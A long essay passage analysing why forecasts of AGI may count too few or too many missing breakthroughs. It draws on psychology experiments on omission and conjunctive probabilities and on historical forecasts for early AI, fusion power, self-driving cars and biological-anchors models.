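The most direct evidence that people underrate what a list leaves out comes from an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012). The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with three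 of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change why cars fail, so "all other problems" should have grown by the full share of the missing branches. The table shows how much it grew, using figures from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*. The last column divides the actual increase by the increase there should have been.

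| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on full tree | "Other" on short tree | Consistent answer | Part of the gap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same short tree the mechanics noticed two and a half times as much of the gap as the students did. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the short one, so the difference could be due to chance.

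Take the earlier case of two listed breakthroughs and two expected hidden ones, with a mean wait of 12 years. If a forecaster notices only 16% of what is missing, as the students did with the first short tree, they allow for about a third of a hidden step and forecast seven years. A forecaster who does as well as the mechanics forecasts 8.4 years. These figures are only illustrative, because a share of car failures isn't a number of steps. Both forecasts allow the same time per step as before and are too short because they undercount the steps.

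In a second experiment, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of missing breakthroughs might similarly make the goal seem closer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Someone who lists "memory" and "continual learning" separately may therefore take the problem more seriously than someone who lists them as one item.

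Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible reasons for the fault-tree result. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure what belongs under "other", or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. That trust can mislead a forecaster's audience, though not forecasters judging their own lists. When Hassabis says that one or two big breakthroughs are missing, a listener may reasonably assume that he would have mentioned a third.

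### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned results like these into a formal theory. In *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is

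P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The main assumption is that *unpacking* a description, which means replacing a general category with a list of its members, usually increases its support and never reduces it:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ)

Suppose a forecaster gives a support of 3 to "the listed breakthroughs are enough" and 1 to "something else is needed". The judged chance of a missing step is then 1/4. If someone names what else might be needed, such as learning from very few examples or a system checking its own reasoning, and this raises the support for "something else is needed" to 2, the judged chance becomes 2/5, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Forecasters can also name possible missing steps deliberately to correct their estimates.

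Doctors give less probability to diagnoses that aren't listed separately, much as the theory predicts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

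In a second test, 52 expert physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average answers added up to 164%. The doctors' error came from the unnamed alternatives, not from a general tendency to overrate whatever one is asked about. When the researchers gave medical students the same patient with only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. A forecaster who asks only whether scaling plus two new ideas will be enough is in the same position as a doctor with one diagnosis in mind.

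Later experiments have found results that contradict the theory. People can judge a category less probable when its description lists only unlikely examples than when it lists none. A forecaster who adds far-fetched examples to "something else is needed" might therefore take hidden steps less seriously.

### Chains of likely events

Even someone who lists every step can be too optimistic about completing them all. Each step can be likely to succeed by some date while the chance that they all do is low. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested whether people recognize this by offering them choices between gambles.

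In the best-known version of this experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) retell in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, people bet on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. The first bet has a 50% chance and wins if a single draw from a half-red bag is red. The second wins if seven draws in a row are red from a bag that is 90% red, which has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance. The third wins if at least one of seven draws is red from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, so they chose the worse bet both times. They seem to have kept their estimates too close to the chance of red on a single draw, which is high in the second bet and low in the third.

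We can infer the direction of the error from these choices, but very little about its size. The bets differ by only two percentage points, so a small misjudgement could produce the result. Later studies found an error in the same direction. Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. People used different strategies in different situations, but they still overestimated the chance that all the events would happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the individual events did not remove the overestimate.

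Suppose AGI needs five breakthroughs, each with an 85% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 44%. Someone whose estimate stays close to 85% will give a date that is much too early, even though their list of breakthroughs is complete. This half of Bar-Hillel's result explains why people allow too little time for the steps as a whole, but not why they leave steps out.

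The other half of the result does affect how many steps people count. Suppose there are ten areas of research, each with a 10% chance of containing a hidden step. The chance that at least one of them does is 65%, but people whose estimates stay too close to 10% will tend to dismiss it. Kahneman and Tversky applied the same reasoning to building projects, which run late if the materials, the workers or the weather cause trouble. A delay may be fairly likely even though each of these problems is unlikely on its own.

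All of this depends on how independent the steps are. If AI systems start doing most of the research, the five breakthroughs might arrive almost together or not at all, and the chance of having all five would be much closer to 85%. We can't tell from a high number alone whether a forecaster is making Bar-Hillel's mistake or believes in Amodei's loop.

### Thinking one knows how something works

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms, at least until someone asks for the details. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Students rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, but much less, or not at all, when the subject was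 the capitals of countries, the plots of films, or procedures such as baking biscuits.

Rozenblit and Keil thought that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. Forecasters may do this with "continual learning". It is easy to say what a model with continual learning would do, and this can make the missing part feel like a single, well-defined problem. If it turns out to be several problems, the forecaster has either listed too few steps or, if they still count it as one step, allowed too little time for it.

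Two of their other findings make the comparison less convincing. People were fairly good at judging their knowledge of procedures, and a research plan is partly a procedure. The illusion was also stronger for devices with more visible parts, probably because people can figure out how a zip works while looking at it and mistake this for something they already knew. That explanation wouldn't apply to an AI method that doesn't exist, because there is nothing to look at.

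The basic effect has replicated better than one of its supposed consequences. A 2013 study reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work became more moderate about it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated this with about a thousand people in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021). Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no less extreme. By analogy, a forecaster might admit to not knowing how continual learning will work without changing their predicted date.

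### Motives and selection

The errors described so far are honest, but a short list of missing breakthroughs is also useful to a founder who needs investors or a laboratory that wants to hire. Buehler and colleagues make the same point about large construction projects, whose promoters may deliberately give low estimates to win political approval.

Motives can't be the whole explanation, since students underestimate how long their own homework will take. To test whether students were trying to look good, Buehler and colleagues told some participants that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and that they would have to report their actual finishing times. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. They said they were about 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, and 37% of them did.

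Some evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously were not too optimistic. The account is third-hand, from a Wikipedia summary quoted in a comment under LessWrong's *Planning Fallacy*. But the homework result doesn't rule it out, because students in both of Buehler's groups gave their predictions to an experimenter.

There is good evidence that founders are unusually optimistic, although it isn't about step counts. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave a business like theirs the same chance. A third put their own chance at ten in ten. These people had already started their businesses, so some of their confidence may have come after the decision.

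People with a financial interest in AI do not always give early dates or short lists of missing steps. Hassabis moved his date for AGI later during 2025, and Erdil and Besiroglu gave late dates despite having an automation startup to promote. A financial motive can also make a list longer. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds world models, and that company will be worth more if language models lack something essential. It is reasonable to suspect that interests affect what people say about AGI, but no study compares the public and private step counts of the same forecasters.

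Selection could produce an undercount even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose a goal needs six breakthroughs, and nine researchers make guesses spread evenly from two to ten, so the average is right. If only those who guess five or fewer think the goal is worth working on and enter the field, the average guess in the field will be 3.5. A journalist who asks these experts will hear a number that is much too low.

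Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo created this kind of selection in the laboratory for *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Their participants decided whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. More entered when the ranking depended on a test of skill than when it depended on chance. The difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers apparently forgot that everyone else in the room had also volunteered because they expected to do well.

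Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, shows a small sign of selection among AI researchers. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among people at conferences on AGI, and 2050 among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Selection would produce a difference in this direction, but people who work on AGI might also just know more about it, and only 29 of the 100 replied.

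### From cars and theses to breakthroughs

These experiments all concern familiar tasks, so applying them to breakthroughs is an inference. The mechanics in the fault-tree study knew that cars have ignition systems, and they underrated a cause they could have named if asked. A hidden step in AI research, however, may be an idea nobody has had, which forecasters could not list even with careful thought.

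The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people allow for unknown steps than about why those steps are unknown. A forecaster makes a psychological error by treating "everything else" as small because it has no name, not by missing some ideas, which every forecaster of AGI will do. People made this error with cars, where the other causes were familiar, and they seem unlikely to do better where the causes are unknown. But the size of the effect, such as the mechanics' 41%, can't be carried over to AGI forecasts.

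The planning fallacy applies less well to AI forecasts. It depends on people neglecting the record of similar cases, and Kahneman and Tversky themselves gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a prediction with few or no similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo later wrote in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique. A student who treats a thesis as unique is mistaken, but AGI may be at least partly unique, and if so it is much less clear what the forecaster has neglected.

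Whether people underestimate may also depend on whose project they are predicting. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers overestimated how long other people would take. The head of an AI laboratory who forecasts AGI is partly predicting the laboratory's own work, while an academic answering a survey is mostly predicting other people's. If the result carries over, the laboratory head's date will tend to be too early and the academic's too late, so the true date could lie between them, and it would be a mistake to treat the later forecasts as unbiased.

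## Forecasts that counted too few steps

Researchers discover some obstacles only after overcoming earlier ones. A list of missing breakthroughs can therefore be too short even when the person who made it was careful and had no incentive to exaggerate progress.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that optimism about AI rested on a "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating an early success as a known share of the way to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, took up the argument and pointed out that calling something a first step already assumes that more steps like it will lead to the last one. He gave the example of climbing a hill, which is no reason to think you will reach the sky if you carry on.

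Bar-Hillel knew the problem from machine translation. In 1960 he argued that no existing program could translate "The box was in the pen" correctly, because choosing the right meaning of "pen" requires knowing that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. Researchers could easily overlook this need for general knowledge of the world while programs were still failing at grammar.

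A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster lists k steps, and each breakthrough brings m new ones into view on average. The new steps reveal others in turn, so the expected total is

k + km + km² + … = k / (1 − m)

as long as m is below one. With two listed steps and one breakthrough every three years, the forecaster expects to wait six years. The true average is 12 years if m is 0.5, and 30 years if m is 0.8.

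Forecasts also improve very slowly in this model. When m is 0.8, each breakthrough removes one step from the list and adds an average of 0.8. Three years of successful work therefore shorten the list from 2 steps to an average of 1.8, and the forecast wait from 6 years to 5.4. A forecaster can update honestly after every breakthrough and still give nearly the same number of years for a long time. If m is one or more, the list does not get shorter on average.

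None of this proves that m is high. If researchers were just as likely to make an early breakthrough with fifty steps remaining as with two, then the breakthrough is not evidence for either number.

### Whether new gaps keep appearing

A similar argument came up in 2025 over the scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasts relied partly on extending the trend on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and adding time for a list of remaining gaps. One critic objected that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the original ones. In terms of the model above, this critic thinks m is high.

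Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, partly agreed. He thought that for earlier benchmarks, it had generally been clearer that solving them would leave AI far from AGI. But he accepted chess as a warning, since people had once expected a machine to need general intelligence to play it well. The critic also complained that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland answered that superhuman coding didn't seem to need much of this ability, and that AI systems already had it to some extent.

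His first reply may be partly hindsight. Once a benchmark is solved, it tends to look as if it was always far from the goal, but the people working on chess in the 1950s did not think chess was far from the goal. His second reply is reasonable for coding, but less so for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection to this method in early 2025. AI companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, which raises those scores more than it raises related skills. Benchmarks also cover the skills that are easiest to measure, and researchers can improve those faster because they can see whether a change helped. Anyone who assumes that other skills will improve as fast as benchmark scores will therefore expect them too soon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have beaten nostalgebraist in a coding contest, but it couldn't do nostalgebraist's job for even an hour.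 The skills it lacked were hard to define precisely, so nobody had made a benchmark for them.

This objection is mainly about the rate of progress, since it applies even if the list of gaps is complete. Lifland's list included tasks with poor feedback, which covers much of what nostalgebraist had in mind, and Lifland also wanted to allow for unknown gaps. But listing a gap doesn't help much if the forecaster then uses progress on things that are easier to measure to estimate how fast AI will cross it.

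Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that AI might speed up engineering much more than new ideas. His example was belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982. It could have run on a computer from the 1960s, so more computing power or faster programmers might not have produced it any sooner. The statistician Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had already published the method in 1962, as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages. Neal had noticed in 1996 that the two were the same. Some of the missing steps may therefore already be published in another field's journals, where an AI system that reads everything could find them. Lifland conceded that his method would not be very informative if AGI needed a new paradigm and benchmark trends did not help to predict one. He did not think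 either was likely to be fully true, and expected that cheap, automated experiments would also produce new paradigms faster.

The events of 2026 fit nostalgebraist's point about measurement. Redwood Research found that AI systems had become able to do very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check, while 80,000 Hours concluded that they still struggle with messy real-world work. The wave of solved mathematical problems also fits, because a proof is easier to check than most work. But those solutions also weaken the claim that new ideas will lag far behind engineering, at least in fields where a computer can check whether an idea is good. And nostalgebraist's guess that the companies' approach would visibly fail around 2027 or 2028 now looks less likely.

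It is harder to tell whether new gaps kept appearing. Hassabis listed no more gaps at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2025. This would suggest that m is well below one only if he stopped naming gaps because researchers had closed them, and we can't tell that from a few interviews.

### Early predictions about AI

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, claimed less than its reputation as a standard example of overconfidence suggests. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months on getting machines to use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on "one or more of these problems" and gave no date for human-level AI.

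The main mistake in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal was to treat large research problems as single steps. It gave "use language" only a few words, but that goal required decades of research. There was some reason for confidence, because computers could already do calculations that only very able people could do. Nobody had yet learned that understanding an ordinary sentence would be much harder for a machine than those calculations.

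Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue mainly used a method researchers already had in the 1950s, searching through possible moves, but ran it on far faster hardware. Simon misjudged how long it would take to get enough computing power, but by the definition used here he missed few if any breakthroughs.

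The young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck quoted in Muehlhauser (2016). They therefore undercounted the steps that would remain after chess. This is a pure example of the first-step fallacy, since the field did achieve great chess but this didn't lead to the other steps.

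I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, started from a more sensible place but still predicted a date that was far too early. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which couldn't play draughts at all. He expected a machine like a human baby to cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only slightly more than that. He guessed 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, so after eight years of research his estimate of the remaining wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Good was right that the abilities people share with animals would be hard for machines. But he described the remaining work mainly as a matter of expense, which leaves little room for new ideas.

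Other famous predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and his denial is believable because the reporter, Brad Darrach, got other things wrong, including Alan Turing's first name. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was still too early.

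McCarthy gave the clearest step count of the period. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said this would take five to 500 years. He was joking, but he separated ideas from effort more clearly than most forecasters do. His count is almost the same as the "one or two" that Hassabis gave 48 years later. Deep learning and the transformer both arrived in between, so if McCarthy's Einsteins were breakthroughs of that size, he counted too few. His range of dates allowed for this, but it was so wide that it ruled out very little.

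Forecasters may miss steps that other people have named, as the optimists did. On a panel in 1961, Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components work together and no single component has a job one can describe. This is a fair description of a modern neural network. He thought inventing one might take "very penetrating insights", and two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated neurons within a decade or two. Dreyfus published his first critique in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

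Muehlhauser concludes that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how strong it was. The boom of the early 1980s, which people sometimes count as a second wave, was mostly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. The data he used contain only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers seem to have responded to the early failures more by not giving dates than by giving later ones.

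### Collected AI forecasts

A larger sample should help separate a general bias from a few bad guesses. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. In 34 of them, it was 16 to 25 years away. If forecasters were counting the remaining steps, the predicted wait should get shorter as researchers complete them. A wait that stays near twenty years could mean that new steps keep appearing, or that twenty years is a comfortable prediction because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check soon.

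There is little evidence about how the predicted wait changed over time. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates and survey results that the original counted as single forecasts. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait is only 0.13, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the wait had little time to shrink. All six predictions from before 1980 had waits below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. This is the best sign in the data that the founders were more optimistic than later forecasters, though it rests on only six predictions.

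Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to show whether the person was an expert, which put some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in both groups. When Armstrong redid the analysis with corrected groups, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the difference fits the idea that people who expect few remaining steps are more likely to work on AGI.

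The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 also gave waits for AGI similar to those in the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. That inference is weaker than it looks because, until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only by being too early. Every prediction in the data that anyone could check was bound to be a failure, so the 15 failures can't show how common undercounting was.

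Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "insight" (breakthroughs) and "grind" (hard work that people can forecast fairly well) has lasted better. To show how hard it is to predict when an insight will come, they used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. A simple rule based on age alone would have given a problem that had been open for 153 years a 14 in 167 chance, or about 8%, of being solved in the next 14. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that AI is harder to forecast than such a proof, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove.

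### Fusion

Fusion power is the best-known example of a forecast date that keeps receding. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, turns the old joke about this into a rule: the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. Under this rule, researchers always estimate that they are halfway to a reactor.

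Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They report that fusion was predicted to be 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. These figures match the curve they fitted for the first plant to send power to the grid. The last two columns of the table are calculations from their figures that count research from 1952 and assume a steady pace.

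| Year | Stated wait | Implied date | Implied share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | 67% |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 64% |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 68% |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 80% |

Between 1992 and 2012, the expected date for fusion became almost thirty years later, while the implied share of completed work stayed the same. Over the next ten years, the date did not change. If fusion researchers had been running into hidden steps, they seem to have run into fewer recently, or private companies have made people more optimistic.

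The data are too poor to support much more. For a first plant, only one of the publications dates from before 2000, so the first row depends almost entirely on a single remark. Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that people quote a number they believe. One of their "50 years" entries comes from a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. About 11 of the 26 entries for commercial power are of this kind. Takeda and colleagues also say the wait has shortened steadily since 1985, but neither straight-line trend is statistically significant, and in one sentence they swap the two slopes.

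In the 1950s, fusion forecasters clearly missed steps. According to Hackaday (2021), the belief that fusion was only a few years away ended when Z-pinch designs proved unworkable. These designs squeeze the hot fuel with the magnetic field of a current running through it, but the fuel was unstable in ways that researchers discovered only by trying to confine it. They needed new ideas about confinement before more effort could help much.

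For later decades, funding is a serious alternative explanation. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a fusion plan with several possible budgets. It projected a demonstration reactor around 1990 under the largest budget and never under the smallest. Actual spending then fell below the smallest. A forecaster who assumed one of the larger budgets could have listed every step needed and still been wrong by decades. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, makes this case in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, from May 2026. He adds that experienced people left the field when money ran short and often didn't come back.

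Other researchers in the same article put more weight on technical problems. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory says a plant would need materials that can survive years of heat and radiation, and would have to breed and recycle its own tritium, one of the fuels, at rates nobody has demonstrated. The National Ignition Facility in California, which first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put in, fires one to three times a day. A power plant would need about ten shots a second, roughly 300,000 to 900,000 times as many. Most of these problems have long been on the list. The two camps disagree about whether they need breakthroughs or only money, and people who run laboratories and start-ups have an interest in the answer being money.

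That disagreement may soon be tested, because money is now much less scarce. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, raised $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). The company expects its SPARC machine to be the second ever to produce net fusion energy (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). Helion, a competitor, plans to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028 (TechSpot, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, 2026). If well-funded companies miss their target dates by as much as the government programmes did, lack of money will seem a much less plausible explanation for the earlier delays.

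Shutaro Takeda, who led the review and co-founded a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that the biggest obstacle is now making all the parts work together, and that solving one part does not automatically solve the others. A forecaster who lists every component can still overlook the work of combining them.

### Self-driving cars

In 2007, six driverless cars finished the Urban Challenge, a race through mock city traffic held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Many people concluded that self-driving cars would arrive soon. But the course had no pedestrians, and the cars depended heavily on laser scanners and detailed maps. To recognise people, gestures and unusual objects reliably, cars needed deep learning, which only showed its strength in image recognition in 2012. Forecasters at the time probably missed at least that one breakthrough.

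Later forecasters had less excuse for counting too few steps. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, began giving rides to families near Phoenix in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. In 2020 it opened a service there to the general public with nobody behind the wheel. Brin was right if the 2017 rides count, and three years too early if they don't. Elon Musk was further off. In 2019 he expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but its first small service opened in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

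Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though only within defined areas. People disagree about how far this falls short of the original goal. In a 2025 argument about when AGI would arrive, one participant described self-driving cars as still basically in beta almost two decades after the race. Another replied that Waymo had essentially solved the problem between 2021 and 2024, and that legal liability was the main thing keeping the cars off the roads. The first had heard that the cars work badly in winter, while the second thought they drive reasonably well in it, but not well enough to protect the company from lawsuits.

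The delay after about 2012 therefore seems to have come more from misjudging the pace of the work than from missing ideas. A car that handles ordinary traffic still has to cope with thousands of rare situations, such as a police officer waving it through a red light. Handling each one takes data, testing and engineering, but seldom a new method. Someone who listed every breakthrough needed for AGI could still forecast it too early by assuming that a method is ready for use soon after it first works.

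### Famous failures and forgotten forecasts

People choose fusion and self-driving cars as examples because their dates slipped. President Kennedy said in 1961 that Americans should land on the Moon before the end of the decade, and they did, but Apollo seldom appears in discussions of how badly people predict technology. A list of famous delays can show that forecasters sometimes undercount the steps needed, but not how often they do.

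The same selection happens within each field. In 1989 a committee led by John Holdren wrote that large-scale commercial fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast is in Takeda and colleagues' data and nothing has yet contradicted it, but it is not a memorable anecdote. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for 15 years, but warned that this period "may be 10 or 500". Far fewer people quote these remarks than quote Simon.

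People who volunteer a forecast also tend to give earlier dates than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. About half of the surveys gave dates very roughly a decade later than the statements, and the rest gave similar dates. People with exciting news have more reason to speak up. A forecaster who measured the bias from public statements alone would therefore overcorrect the answers of ordinary researchers.

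The best early evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, because it included people with no wish to publish a prediction. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50. Well over half therefore expected them by 2022 and were too early. The other 42% were not, which is a much better record than the famous quotations would suggest. But the survey had no question about how many breakthroughs were still needed, so the early answers could have come from counting too few of them or from overestimating the pace of research.

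## Forecasts that counted too many steps

Forecasters can also overestimate how many breakthroughs are needed, and so predict too late a date. In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a test of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best language model solved 6.9% of them. The researchers thought making models bigger would be an impractical way to get much further, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Fifteen months later Google's Minerva solved 50.3%.

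Google made Minerva by training an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave the answer it reached most often. Writing out the working and repeating the attempts were both recent techniques, so new ideas did help. But Minerva scored 33.6% without the repeated attempts, so well over half of the improvement came from other things, mainly the model's size and training data.

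Because AGI has not arrived, evidence that forecasters counted too many steps has to come from narrower goals that AI has already reached. The best evidence comes from contests with a fixed date, where forecasters can be wrong in either direction.

### Computing power instead of ideas

Minerva is a case of *substitution*, in which more computing power or data does what people expected to need a new idea. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is an older case. He was right that translating it takes general knowledge of the world, and many researchers assumed that giving machines this knowledge would require a new method. From 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had people enter common-sense facts by hand, but language models later learned enough of them from ordinary text. A forecaster who listed "a method for entering common sense" as a needed breakthrough would have counted one too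 many, though they would probably also have missed the transformer.

We can roughly measure a missing idea by how many years of growth in computing power would make up for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, the computing power available for training the leading models has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. An idea that cuts the computing power needed for training tenfold is therefore equivalent to 1.8 years of growth. Without it, developers would get to the same place less than two years later, provided they could keep paying, so it wouldn't be a breakthrough in the strict sense. An idea that cuts the requirement a millionfold is equivalent to almost 11 years of growth, and without it developers would probably run out of money or chips before they got there.

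Suppose a forecaster lists k steps, each with a chance s of being unnecessary, and misses h others. The average number of steps the goal really needs is

k(1 − s) + h

so the list is too long when ks is greater than h. If s is 0.5 and there are two hidden steps, a list of six is one step too long and a list of two is one step too short. Other things being equal, then, overcounting is a bigger danger for someone with a list like LeCun's than for someone with a list like Hassabis's.

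### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast relied almost completely on substituting computation for new ideas. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computation, rather than listing the missing ideas. She modeled better algorithms as a multiplier on computing power, which gives what forecasters call *effective compute*.

Her central date was in the 2050s, which Alexander considers no longer plausible. She and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that the model required about twelve orders of magnitude of growth, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at Epoch's.

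| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to cover the distance | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's growth | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2031 |

These dates are cruder than those from the models, which let growth vary over time. But they show that most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%.

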